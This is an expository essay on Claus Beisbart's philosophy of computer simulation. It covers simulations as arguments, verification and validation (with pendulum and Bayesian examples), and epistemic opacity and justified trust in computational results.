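# Claus Beisbart on validation, trust and when computational outputs warrant belief

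## How can a computer simulation tell us anything about the world?

A computer simulation is a run of a program that approximately solves equations describing how a system changes over time. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began to run simulations shortly after the Second World War, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), the method has since spread to fields as different as astrophysics and sociology. Claus Beisbart, a professor at the University of Bern, is one of the philosophers of science who ask what justifies scientists in believing the results. According to the Oeschger Centre's *How climate science and philosophy learn from each other*, he took a doctorate in physics and did research in cosmology at Oxford before writing a second dissertation in philosophy.

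The question arises because simulations yield beliefs about things that nobody has observed. For example, astronomers have concluded from simulations that the planets would greatly disturb small bodies on circular orbits at most locations in the solar system. They studied the output of a computer, which is a different system from the solar system, and did not observe bodies on all those orbits.

The *target system* is the real or imagined system that a simulation is about. A scientist first writes down assumptions about the target, usually as equations, and these make up the *conceptual model*. Often nobody can solve these equations by hand, and a digital computer cannot work through quantities that change continuously. The scientist therefore replaces the equations with an approximation that proceeds in small steps. This approximation is the *computational model*, which the program solves.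 Anyone who wants to learn about the target from the output therefore has to bridge two gaps, one between the computational model and the conceptual model and one between the conceptual model and the target.

### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that to run a simulation is to carry out an argument. The scientist puts in things already known as premises and gets a conclusion out. Everybody agrees that people can learn from arguments, so on this view it is no mystery that they can learn from simulations.

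Beisbart models this answer on John Norton's account of thought experiments, which raise the same puzzle, since Galileo could argue about falling bodies by imagining them, without dropping anything. Norton, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, holds that thought experiments are simply arguments, and he has defended this claim by reconstructing cases that critics thought could not be reconstructed as arguments. Beisbart applies two of Norton's theses to simulations. According to the *reconstruction thesis*, one can restate every computer simulation as an argument that has the same power to justify beliefs. According to the *practice thesis*, whoever runs the simulation actually executes this argument by doing so.

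Beisbart has reservations about Norton's view even when it is applied to thought experiments, for which Norton devised it. He thinks that in many thought experiments people just see what would happen, without deriving it from anything. People can't do this with simulations, so the view may suit simulations better than thought experiments.

The reconstruction thesis is less trivial than it may seem. Programs consist of statements, but these statements are commands, and one command does not support another in the way a premise supports a conclusion. Some translation is therefore necessary, and Beisbart uses a small example to show how to do it.

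### A piece of gum on a thread

A piece of gum hangs from the ceiling and swings. Gravity pulls it down, friction slows it, and somebody may push it at regular intervals. Under some standard idealisations the gum is a pendulum, and its angle φ from the vertical obeys the equation

φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ − (γ/m) φ′ + (f₀/ml) cos ωt

φ′ is the angular velocity and φ″ is its rate of change. The other letters stand for gravity (g), the length of the thread (l), the mass of the gum (m), the strength of friction (γ), and the strength and frequency of the pushes (f₀ and ω). This equation is the conceptual model. Physicists simulate it because it has no analytic solution for some values of these quantities.

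The simplest technique for the purpose is the Euler method. It divides time into steps of length Δt and treats the velocity and the acceleration as constant within each step, with the values they had at its beginning. Beisbart restates a run of the resulting program as follows:

- P1. At the start, the angle of the pendulum has the value φ₀.
- P2. At the start, its angular velocity has the value V₀.
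- P3. At each later step, the angle equals the previous angle plus Δt times the previous angular velocity.
- P4. At each later step, the angular velocity equals the previous angular velocity plus Δt times the acceleration that the equation gives for the previous step.
- Co. Therefore, the angle and the angular velocity take such and such values at the later steps.

The program receives only numbers, but the scientist uses them to represent angles and velocities in certain units, so the premises have empirical content. The argument is deductively valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are.

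Beisbart gives no numbers, so suppose that g/l is 9.81 (a thread about a metre long), that γ/m is 0.5, and that nobody pushes the gum. It starts from rest at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), and the program uses steps of 0.1 seconds. In the first step the angle stays the same because the initial velocity is zero, while the velocity becomes 0.1 × (−9.81 × sin 0.5), or −0.470. In the second step the angle falls to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.470, or 0.453. The last column of the table comes from a calculation with much smaller steps.

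| Time (s) | Angle, Euler method | Angular velocity, Euler method | Angle, accurate solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | −0.470 | 0.477 |
| 0.2 | 0.453 | −0.917 | 0.412 |

After 0.2 seconds the simulated gum has covered little more than half the distance it should have covered according to the conceptual model. The computer has made no mistake, since the value 0.453 does follow from P1 to P4. But P3 and P4 are false of a pendulum that obeys the original equation, as any physicist knows.

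Beisbart begins with a smaller discrepancy, which is due to roundoff errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a machine that has to add 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰. The printed numbers therefore differ slightly from the numbers that P1 to P4 entail, and the premises contradict the conclusion instead of supporting it. Beisbart weakens the conclusion to the claim that the angles take *approximately* the values that the computer prints. Rewriting the premises to describe how the machine adds would also remove the contradiction, but hardly any scientist knows those details, and the argument is supposed to capture how scientists think about their simulations.

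In the run above, roundoff is negligible and the error comes from the step size. One could replace P3 and P4 with the original equation and loosen "approximately" to cover this error too, which would require a margin of at least 0.041 radians on either side. Or one could leave the argument alone and say that the scientist draws a further inference, outside the simulation proper, about the equation of real interest. Beisbart prefers the further inference because he thinks the first option strays too far from what the computer achieves. He does not think the choice matters much, because the concept of a simulation is too loose to single out one correct reconstruction.

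The margin of error matters, however, and on either option somebody needs a reason to trust it. Scientists can rarely derive exact error bounds, but they often know how the error depends on the step size. For example, shortening the step to 0.01 seconds gives an Euler result of 0.415 radians after 0.2 seconds and reduces the error from 0.041 to about 0.004 radians.

Beisbart thinks the same recipe works for a large class of simulations, at least those without random elements. Some premises give the initial state, and another is that the target evolves *as if* somebody applied the algorithm to its characteristics. One must be able to break this last premise down into claims about the target, for example that a total force is the sum of three component forces. In his view, a program that predicted the target's behaviour with a black box would probably not count as a simulation. A run on its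 own shows only that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. To infer the conclusion itself, a scientist must already accept the premises.

### Who carries out the argument?

The practice thesis is stronger than the reconstruction thesis, since it implies that somebody reasons from P1 to the conclusion. This raises the question of who does the reasoning, because the scientist does not go through the steps and Beisbart does not want to claim that computers think.

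Beisbart turns to the *extended mind hypothesis*, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. On this hypothesis, cognitive processes can reach beyond the skull. Someone who multiplies 134 by 4.5 on a pocket calculator forms a coupled system with it, and the whole system does the multiplication. In the same way, Beisbart suggests, the scientist and the computer form a coupled system that reasons through the simulation. He combines this with Ralph Wedgwood's account of reasoning, on which some mental states cause a new one because they make it rational. Each time the program updates a variable, the coupled system moves from some beliefs to a new one. The machine's states count as beliefs only because the scientist gives the variables their meaning and would endorse their values.

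In a 2023 interview with the Swiss magazine Horizons, Beisbart was still wondering whether a human being and a computer might together become a "complex subject of cognition".

The extended mind hypothesis is controversial. If it is false, nobody literally reasons from P1 to the conclusion, and the practice thesis fails as it stands. The reconstruction thesis is unaffected, because it does not refer to minds. Beisbart concedes that running a simulation may count as executing an argument only if one stretches the words a bit. He thinks his view would be seriously threatened only if simulations turned out to produce knowledge in a completely different way.

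This fallback is reasonable, but it has a drawback that Beisbart does not discuss. A scientist who has not gone through the steps, not even as part of a larger system, must rely on a different and much shorter argument: the program implements these premises and the machine ran it properly, so the output follows from them. This argument depends on an empirical claim about the machine, which P1 to P4 do not include. Whether a scientist may rely on that claim without following the computation is what philosophers call the problem of opacity.

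### Premises that nobody believes

The premises considered so far were at least roughly true, but many simulations have premises that are not. Cosmologists who simulate how galaxies form track artificial particles, each representing some portion of the matter in the universe, and they agree that no such particles exist. Engineers who simulate fluids add an "eddy viscosity" to keep the calculation stable, but they do not believe it is real. An argument with false premises does not ordinarily teach us anything about the world, so we need to explain how these simulations can.

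One reply is that the argument concerns a model system and not the target. The cosmologist learns how a swarm of imaginary particles behaves, then uses further considerations to apply this knowledge to the universe. Alternatively, one can reword the premises to state that matter in the universe is distributed *as if* such particles had produced the distribution, or that the target follows certain equations *to some approximation*. These premises may well be true.

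Both replies save the reconstruction thesis, but neither does much to help a cosmologist decide whether to believe the result. On the first reply, the cosmologist still has to justify the step from the model to the universe. On the second, the cosmologist needs a reason to think that the universe behaves as if it contained the particles. Beisbart admits both points. He adds that one can probably state the missing justification as an argument too, which is plausible, but someone still has to provide that argument.

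### Why not call them experiments?

A rival explanation is that simulations are experiments. Scientists often call them "computer experiments", and the similarity goes beyond the name, because scientists running a simulation also vary the initial conditions, wait for the outcome, and sometimes get a surprise. If simulations are experiments, the puzzle seems to go away, since nobody doubts that experiments yield knowledge.

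In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2017) argues that they are not. He holds that a person experiments on a system only if she intervenes on it and observes it, both with the overriding aim of learning how it reacts. In a simulation, the only systems she could be experimenting on are the computer and the target.

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, had argued in 2009 that simulations are experiments on the computer itself. Beisbart replies that scientists do not in general observe the computer in the relevant sense. If the number 1.2 on a printout gives the surface temperature of a simulated star, hardly any user could infer from it what state the processor was in. Some users even submit their programs to a network that assigns each job to a machine at random, and never find out which machine it was. Beisbart grants that one may stretch the word "observe" to get around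 this, but he has a second argument, which seems better and does not depend on definitions. He imagines a mathematical genius who carries out any algorithm within milliseconds and makes the same kinds of errors as a computer. Scientists could use her answers for exactly the same purposes as the output of a simulation, and she would not have experimented on anything. So even if every simulation does include an experiment on the hardware, that experiment is not what justifies the result.

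The target is an even less likely candidate, because a cosmologist who simulates galaxies neither intervenes on them nor observes them, though the philosopher of science Margaret Morrison has shown sympathy for the idea. Beisbart adds that simulations suffer from what he calls *over-control*. In an experiment, the assumptions needed to set it up must not already entail the result. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the earth's motion through the ether in the 1880s, their set-up left open what they would find. A physicist simulating their experiment would have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the earth moves relative to the ether or that it does not, and the result would follow from that assumption.

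Physicists also do experiments on fluids whose equations they already know, so one may object that the outcome of these experiments, too, follows from what they know. Beisbart answers that they could run the same experiment without knowing the equations, whereas a simulation cannot run without its model. A simulation therefore cannot refute its own assumptions unless somebody brings in data or other knowledge from outside.

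Beisbart explains the similarities between simulations and experiments by proposing that simulations allow scientists to *model* possible experiments, and that many simulations do model them. Setting the initial conditions stands in for an intervention, and looking at the output stands in for an observation. The experiment need not be one that humans could perform. He remarks that in cosmology we may think of experiments that only God could carry out.

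Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, look more like experiments, especially when the randomness comes from a physical device. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) deny that this changes how the simulations produce knowledge. Beisbart explains that scientists do not care about the random details and try to keep the fluctuations too small to matter, and that the aspects of the result they do care about still follow from the assumptions.

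Florian Boge disagrees with Beisbart in *Why computer simulations are not inferences* (2018). He accepts that simulations follow the logic of arguments but denies that scientists use them as they use arguments. He regards them as surrogate experiments, which scientists knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system. The two views are closer than they look, since on both accounts the scientist needs some independent reason to think that what happens in the simulation matches what happens in the target.

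### Is the result new?

If simulations are arguments, a scientist who already knew the premises seems to learn nothing from running one, because the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. This is an old worry about arguments in general.

Beisbart argues in a footnote that people do not know everything that follows from what they know, and that a conclusion can be new in the sense that nobody believed it before. He adds that anyone who demands a stronger kind of novelty should explain what it is. Parker (2020) does so in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, where knowledge counts as *genuinely new* for a person only if the person's earlier knowledge did not already warrant it. Whatever follows logically or mathematically from that earlier knowledge counts as already warranted. If you know your height (1.8 metres), your weight (75.5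 kilograms) and the formula for the body mass index, you gain no genuinely new knowledge by working out that your index is 23.3.

Parker then describes two imaginary scientists. Sarah, an astrophysicist, wants to know whether an undiscovered planet could explain the odd orbits of some icy bodies beyond Neptune. She knows that Newton's physics is accurate enough for this purpose, and her simulations only bring out what it entails. Her knowledge is new in the psychological sense, which can be very valuable, but it is not genuinely new. Sam, a meteorologist, consults a forecasting system that he did not build. He may not have seen the weather observations that went into it, and he lacks much of the specialist knowledge behind the model. But he knows that it almost always predicts summer temperatures in his city to within a few degrees. When the system predicts 41 °C for the day after tomorrow,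 he can learn something that did not follow from anything he knew before. For Sam the forecast is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence that other evidence exists, in this case other people's observations.

The argument view fits Sarah's case very well but Sam's less easily. As Parker grants, the forecast contains no information beyond what went into the model, so there is an argument here, and the people who built the system and fed in the data may know its premises. But it is not Sam's argument, because he trusts the forecast for its track record, whereas Beisbart's coupled system requires a scientist who endorses the rules in the program. The reconstruction thesis can explain why the forecast is likely to be right, but not why Sam is entitled to believe it.

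Grünke raises a different objection to the view in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022), his Karlsruhe dissertation. In a chapter written with J. Schweer, he accepts that a run is a deductive argument and that deduction can lead to new insights. But he denies that this suffices to explain how scientists learn from simulations, because they are often not interested in a single run. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents move on a checkerboard according to their preferences about neighbours, and even mild preferences tend to produce separate districts. No single run can show this tendency, so scientists have to try many settings and generalise, which is induction. Similarly, climate scientists can run a model with only natural influences, run it again with human influences added, and infer from the difference what has caused the warming.

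Beisbart could accept nearly all of this. He limits the argument view to a single run, not the whole study around it, and he expects the further inferences in the study to be mostly inductive, though still inferences. Grünke and Schweer answer that experimenters also need inferences to get from their results to the world, so pointing to the inferential character of the whole study blurs the contrast with experiments that the argument view was meant to bring out.

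This answer does not quite succeed, because the contrast is about where new information comes from. Experimenters get it from the system they observe, while a scientist who compares a hundred runs of Schelling's checkerboard still learns only what the model implies. But Grünke is right that an account of a single run is too narrow for the title of Beisbart's paper.

The most serious gap, which Beisbart points out himself, is that the reconstruction provides no reason to think its premises are true. Meteorologists can know tomorrow's weather from a simulation only if the initial values match the real atmosphere and the model reflects how the atmosphere behaves. Similarly, even a flawless run of the pendulum program, with steps as small as one likes, gives no reason to believe that the friction on a real piece of gum grows in proportion to its speed. Beisbart leaves the task of supporting the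 premises to *validation*, the work of showing that the results are accurate enough about the target for the intended use, and in 2012 he sets it aside.

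## What does it take to validate a simulation?

Seven years after setting validation aside, Beisbart edited a book about it with Nicole Saam, a sociologist at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. *Computer Simulation Validation* (2019) has 43 chapters and more than a thousand pages, and its contributors include mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and working scientists from several fields. In the *Introduction* (2019), Beisbart and Saam say they published the book because they thought validation needed more attention in practice and in theory. Very rigorous validation methods have proved useful in engineering, and the editors think a key open issue is whether other disciplines can adopt them.

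The book allows more than one definition of validation. In *Computer Simulation Validation*, a review for researchers who simulate societies, Neumann illustrates the disagreement with two of the book's chapters. Saam writes about models that researchers build together with the people affected by a problem, often an environmental one. Such a model counts as validated if the community uses it. Michael Mäs writes about models of how people influence each other's opinions. For him, validation means comparing the model with the world, which is difficult because opinions are hard to measure. A model could pass Saam's test and still make false predictions, so readers who are told that a model is valid need to know which sense the writer means.

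### Five questions about validation

In *What is Validation of Computer Simulations?*, Beisbart (2019) compares definitions of validation from the literature. They all treat validation as an evaluation but differ on five questions, which the example of the gum on its thread can illustrate.

People who validate a simulation may evaluate its results, its model or its computer code. "The model" can mean the conceptual or the computational model. The pendulum equation, for example, may be accurate enough even if a program that solves it in steps of 0.1 seconds is not. Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, adds that "simulation" may mean either one run or a code that people can run with many different settings. A physicist may have good reason to trust one run of the pendulum program without having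 reason to trust the program for every starting angle. Imbert (2019), in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, the last chapter of the volume, takes validation to concern the whole inquiry, including how scientists organise their work and use the results.

Definitions also differ on the standard a simulation must meet, which may be truth, accuracy, credibility or something else. Truth is too strict for most simulations, because their numbers are nearly always slightly off. Accuracy depends on the purpose. An error of 0.04 radians hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the gum will hit a lamp, but matters to someone who wants to measure gravity with it. Credibility differs from accuracy because a simulation may be accurate before anybody has reason to think so.

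People also have to decide what kind of verdict to reach and how strong the case for it must be. They may say how good the simulation is, for example that its angles are off by 0.02 radians on average, or whether it passes a test with a threshold they fixed beforehand. Ten seconds of agreement with a real piece of gum may be enough evidence for a classroom, but an engineer who uses a similar program to predict how the load on a crane will swing should require stronger evidence.

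Finally, people disagree about whether validation requires a comparison with measured data. In *Validation of Computer Simulations from a Kuhnian Perspective* (2018), his contribution to the volume, Eckhart Arnold of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities assumes that proper validation always has an empirical component. In his own chapter, *What is a Computer Simulation and What does this Mean* (2019), Beisbart uses a wider notion, which allows a simulation to be validated on the basis of well-confirmed theory, without directly comparing its output with data.

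### Checking the premises and the inference

According to a common slogan, scientists *verify* a simulation to make sure they are solving the equations right, and *validate* it to make sure they are solving the right equations. The argument view suggests how the two activities fit together. If a simulation run is an argument, its conclusion is likely to be true if the premises are likely to be true and strongly support it. Beisbart derives a two-step strategy from this idea, taking the assumptions of the conceptual model as the premises.

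In the first step, scientists use well-confirmed theory or measurements of the relevant quantities to check that these assumptions are accurate enough. In the second step, called verification, they check that the result follows from the assumptions. They look for programming errors and hardware failures, estimate the errors from step size and roundoff, and work out how uncertainty in the assumptions affects the result.

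Beisbart thinks the strategy is sensible in principle but often impossible to carry out, because scientists cannot make a strong enough case for the premises. Even a well-confirmed theory has to be combined with parameter values, initial conditions and other assumptions, many of them uncertain. For example, a physicist can look up the strength of gravity and measure the thread. But the easiest way to find out how strongly friction slows the gum is to watch it swing and see which value makes the model fit, which already involves comparing the model with data.

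In most cases, therefore, scientists run the simulation, compare the output with measurements and reason back to the premises, some of which are uncertain. They use the simulation to derive some consequences of these uncertain premises. If the consequences turn out to be true, this confirms the premises to some extent, and with them other consequences that nobody has checked yet. Philosophers call this reasoning *hypothetico-deductive*.

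How far the confirmation extends depends on the premises. If the pendulum program gets the first ten swings right, that is good evidence that it will get the eleventh right too. It is weaker evidence about a piece of gum on a stiff wire that starts almost upright, because that gum moves much faster and the friction may no longer be proportional to its speed. Climate scientists face the same problem, since they can compare their models with past measurements but need them to predict what happens under conditions that have not yet occurred.

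Beisbart's argument view can accommodate the comparison with data, but he does not think it has particularly interesting implications for that comparison. He also calls the view "a bit artificial" here, because simulations are opaque and nobody can survey the argument and check it with the tools of logic. On the argument view, scientists have to show that the argument is sound, but the view gives them little help in doing so.

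Beisbart finds more guidance in the methodology of experiments, which he admits is ironic, since he denies that simulations are experiments. Suppose a simulation of fluid flowing through a tiny channel indicates that rough walls greatly reduce the flow. He thinks the scientists should repeat it with many different patterns of roughness, as experimenters would have to do with real channels. Parker had already pointed out that simulation scientists, like experimenters, can support a result by ruling out possible errors. The comparison is limited because experimenters have to worry about faulty instruments and outside disturbances, which are absent from most simulations. Simulation scientists also have to show that the program reproduces how the target would react, which experimenters can observe directly.

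### Does a good fit make verification unnecessary?

The step size matters even when the output matches the measurements, because the match may come from errors that cancel. Suppose that the gum's thread is really 1.9 metres long but the physicist has written down one metre, and that the program uses steps of 0.1 seconds. The gum again starts from rest at 0.5 radians. After 0.2 seconds, the simulated gum and the real gum are both at 0.453 radians. The wrong length makes the simulated gum fall too fast, the coarse steps delay its fall, and at that moment the two errors cancel. But after half a second the program gives 0.073 radians, while the real gum is still at about 0.241.

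In *On Right Solutions and Right Equations*, a conference talk about climate simulations, Beisbart (2019) argues that scientists can rationally infer further results from a good fit only if they already have some confidence in the conceptual model and in the verification. He concludes that verification is prior to validating the simulation. He does not deny that the two can serve each other, but he thinks they have different goals and standards and that scientists can keep them apart.

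Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science, denies that scientists can do this for highly complex simulations such as climate models. According to Kadowaki, he has two main reasons. One is that the purely mathematical arguments for the accuracy of such programs are weak. The other is that scientists develop the models in cycles. They adjust the equations in response to what the program does, and the program in response to how well the output fits the data, so in the end they can justify the equations and the program only together.

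The second reason is not convincing. In the volume's chapter on this dispute, Beisbart replies that a model's history does not matter as long as scientists can verify and validate each version afresh. Kadowaki, who otherwise sides with Winsberg, accepts this reply but points out that it assumes scientists can verify a version without relying on data about the target. So the dispute depends on Winsberg's first reason.

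Beisbart objects that Winsberg overlooks a technique called the *method of manufactured solutions*. To verify a program one would like to compare its output with an exact solution, which scientists usually lack. With this technique one picks a solution first and then changes the equation to fit it. For the gum, with the values used earlier (9.81 for gravity divided by length and 0.5 for friction divided by mass), one could pick the motion φ = 0.5 cos t. The gum does not move in this way by itself, but it would if somebody pushed it in the right way at every moment. Inserting the chosen motion into the equation gives the extra acceleration that the pushes would have to provide:

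−0.5 cos t − 0.25 sin t + 9.81 sin(0.5 cos t)

One adds this term to the program, runs it and compares the output with 0.5 cos t. If the programmer has implemented the Euler method correctly, halving an already small step should roughly halve the error.

Kadowaki makes two objections. The technique tests the program on a changed equation, and passing that test does not guarantee that the program solves the original one correctly. It also works best when the solutions are smooth, whereas simulations of galaxies involve shock waves and other abrupt changes. Some extensions can handle simple jumps, but they require a grid that follows each jump, which would be impractical for turbulent fluids. Kadowaki grants that someone may still find a better method.

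Kadowaki examined six codes for simulating galaxies, published between 2000 and 2015, and found that the later codes generally came with more tests. Scientists added some of these tests in response to errors in earlier codes, and used them to explore how different codes behave as well as to confirm that a particular code was accurate. Kadowaki concludes that astrophysicists do not strictly separate verification from validation, and do not always need to.

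These objections count against the claim that scientists can complete verification by mathematics alone. They are weaker against Beisbart's claim that verification comes first, because he requires only *some* prior confidence, which a collection of imperfect tests can provide. Winsberg would still be right about cases in which scientists trust the program mainly because its output has matched the data. In those cases, they cannot use that trust to rule out that the match is due to errors cancelling out.

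The same entanglement makes it hard to locate the mistake when the output does *not* match the data, since it may lie in the theory, in a simplification or in the code. Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, discuss this as a new form of a problem the physicist Pierre Duhem raised about theories, that scientists cannot test their assumptions one at a time. Arnold thinks the problem is smaller in practice than it looks, because scientists know which assumptions have a good track record. They will suspect a bug in their program long before they suspect quantum mechanics. This is good advice about where to look first, but it works less well for climate models, because they contain many simplifications and it is hard to separate their track records.

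### How much should a good fit count?

The hypothetico-deductive account implies that a good fit supports a simulation but not by how much. Beisbart (2019), in *Simulation Validation from a Bayesian Perspective*, uses probabilities to address this. According to Bayesian epistemology, rational belief comes in degrees that obey the rules of probability, and people should revise these degrees in a fixed way when they get new evidence. Let A be the claim that the simulation is accurate enough for its purpose, and F the observation that its output fits the data well. After observing F, a scientist should believe A to the degree

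P(A | F) = P(F | A) P(A) / [P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A)]

Suppose the scientist starts with a probability of 0.5 that the simulation is accurate enough. A good fit has probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it is not. After a good fit, the probability that the simulation is accurate enough rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

Now suppose the scientist had *tuned* the model to the same data, that is, adjusted its parameters until the output fitted. Even an inaccurate model would then probably fit, say with probability 0.8. A good fit would then raise the probability of A only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

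| Data used for the test | Good fit if accurate enough | Good fit if not | Probability of A after a good fit | Probability of A after a poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Data used for tuning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The graphs of output and data may look equally impressive in both cases, but they do not show what matters, which is how easily the simulation could have fitted the data if it were inaccurate. Parker has made a similar complaint without using Bayesian probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that too much evaluation of simulations does little more than put output and data side by side, and that scientists should ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give these results if the hypothesis of interest were false.

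The initial probability also needs a basis. Beisbart argues that a simulation can inherit credibility from its conceptual model, but only indirectly, since the program at best provides partial and approximate solutions to that model. He closes this gap with what he calls *Bayesian verification*. Verification can raise the probability that a simulation is accurate enough even when the data stay the same. If the conceptual model and the program's solution of it each have an independent probability of 0.7 of being accurate enough, the probability that both are is 0.49, roughly the 0.5 assumed above. (This ignores the chance that errors cancel.) If further tests of the program raise the second figure to 0.95, the initial probability becomes about 0.67, and a good fit to new data then raises it to about 0.86 instead of 0.75.

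Beisbart compares the Bayesian approach with falsificationism, on which scientists try to refute a simulation and a good fit means only that they have not yet succeeded. He argues that the Bayesian approach goes beyond mere calibration and can provide the foundations for a sound evaluation. It is certainly better at explaining why some fits count for more than others. But scientists rarely know the probabilities it requires. For example, to estimate how often an inaccurate climate model would fit the temperature record, they would need to know what inaccurate climate models tend to be like, and they may reasonably disagree about that. The calculation is probably most useful for showing which estimate they disagree about.

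### Simulations that nobody validates

Some scientists do not compare their simulations with data. Brian Heath and two colleagues surveyed articles published between January 1998 and July 2008 on agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules. Neumann reports that 65% of the surveyed models had incomplete validation or none. The figure is old, but Neumann still regards validation as an open issue in the field.

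Arnold uses the same survey to argue that large parts of social simulation are "pre-scientific", meaning that they have not yet been able to produce results that anybody can confirm by a reasonable procedure. He particularly criticizes theoretical models without a specific application. Rainer Hegselmann, a philosopher who co-developed a widely cited model of how opinions change, told an interviewer that he did not think a certain kind of laboratory experiment would help. Arnold replies that if experiments do not help, it is hard to see how models that nobody has tested in the laboratory or the field could help either.

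He also explains why the lack of data is especially harmful in this area. A historian who does not know how a process works in detail can leave the details vague, but a program will not run until every step has a rule. Where nobody knows the real mechanism, the programmer has to write a speculative rule.

Arnold's evidence is limited, as he partly acknowledges. He discusses selected examples, says that practices vary too much for a general conclusion, and expects that they may improve because modellers themselves have grown tired of untested models. He also accepts that some of these models are useful as thought experiments. Schelling's checkerboard, for instance, shows without data on real cities that mild preferences *can* produce separate districts, though one would need such data to claim that mild preferences separated the districts of Chicago.

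## Can we trust a result without following how it was computed?

Even scientists who have tested a simulation carefully have not followed its computation step by step. The British climate model HadCM3, for example, advances in half-hour steps. A 400-year run takes about seven million steps, each with calculations for many points on the globe, which is more than anyone could check by hand.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemic opacity* for this situation. Under his 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys takes the elements of a simulation to be its computations, so every large simulation is essentially opaque to human beings.

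### What makes a simulation opaque?

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition unclear and too narrow. Humphreys does not say how finely to divide the computation. If each element is the calculation of the whole climate at a given time, scientists can know the elements quite well, because the output includes their results. If each element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant. Scientists also use instruments without knowing every detail of how they work.

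Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, and Nico Formanek, of the High Performance Computing Center in Stuttgart, offer a clearer version in *Grounds for trust* (2018). They regard a simulation as a justification and call it opaque to people who cannot access and survey all of its steps. The idea of surveying comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by having a computer check more than a thousand configurations, too many for any mathematician to check by hand.

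Beisbart replies that this only restates the familiar difficulty that nobody can verify a simulation by hand. He also thinks it leaves something out, because knowing and checking every computation in a run doesn't guarantee understanding why it ended as it did. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has done both. Suppose that a variable exceeds 1 at some step because it exceeded 0.8 one step earlier and two other variables each exceeded 0.1. Susan knows all four values, but she may not see that the later value is above 1 *because* of the other three. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

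Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. For example, the climate model HadCM3 was used to project that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. It is not too hard to *know* why this figure came out. It follows from the model's initial state and equations, provided that the program solves the equations accurately enough, and scientists can often use verification to make a good case that it does.

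*Understanding* why is much harder. Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who thinks understanding includes being able to work out what would happen in slightly different cases. The scientists would have to be able to say how far the sea would rise if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change to get 0.32 metres instead.

One may object that scientists can simply change the model and run it again. Beisbart answers that this takes a lot of computing time and that they mostly learn rough tendencies from it. He cites a measurement from 2011, in which one processor needed about four hours to simulate a month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, the 110 years of the sea-level projection would take about seven months. Faster computers weaken his point about computing time. He also leaves open whether further runs should count, because that depends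 on whether the scientist has to understand the outcome alone or together with the computer.

Beisbart defines opacity mainly as a lack of understanding. Bugs are harder to find in a program whose outcomes nobody understands, and scientists who cannot explain the simulated rise cannot use it to explain a real one. But people can have good reasons to believe a result they do not understand. Whether they should believe that the model implies a rise of 0.44 metres depends on whether the program works as intended, and philosophers disagree about who has to know that it does.

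### Why a good inference is not enough

Trusting a result means relying on it without checking it oneself. People do this for good reasons, bad reasons and sometimes no reason, so scientists' trust in their simulations does not show that that trust is justified.

In *Advancing Knowledge Through Computer Simulations?*, Beisbart (2017) asks when scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results. He calls the chapter, published in *The Science and Art of Simulation I* (Resch, Kaminski and Gehring 2017), a "Socratic exercise", after Socrates' habit of examining what his fellow citizens claimed to know. Beisbart starts from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. If a simulation yields something new, nobody can look up whether it is true, so scientists can only ask whether they are justified in believing it.

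Strictly speaking, the output describes only what Beisbart calls the *model in the computer*, which is whatever the machine actually solved, including any roundoff errors and faults. Scientists therefore have to rule out serious bugs, roundoff errors and hardware failures before they can draw inferences from the computational model to the conceptual model and then to the target.

Beisbart first considers a simple answer, that a scientist is justified in believing the result if she is justified in believing the equations and the simulation in fact works as intended. He gives two reasons why this is not enough. If the simulation only had to work, it would be hard to see why scientists bother to verify their programs. The simple answer also makes justification depend on facts the scientist may know nothing about.

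To illustrate the latter problem, Beisbart describes a traveller called Peter who has not followed the news for a few days. In a café, a stranger tells him what has happened in his home country. If Peter has no evidence about whether she is trustworthy, her actual trustworthiness does not seem to affect whether he is justified in believing her. Now suppose Peter runs two simulations with the same equations, and one of them has a hardware failure. According to the simple answer, he is justified in believing one result and not the other, even if he has the same information about both.

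*Internalists* about justification reject this. In the version that Beisbart calls *mentalism*, whether people are justified depends only on their own mental states, so Peter must be equally justified in both cases. In another version, *accessibilism*, people must have access to their reasons. This threatens a regress, because people would then need beliefs about their reasons, reasons for those beliefs, and so on. *Externalists* allow justification to depend on facts outside a person's mind or grasp, such as whether the machine worked.

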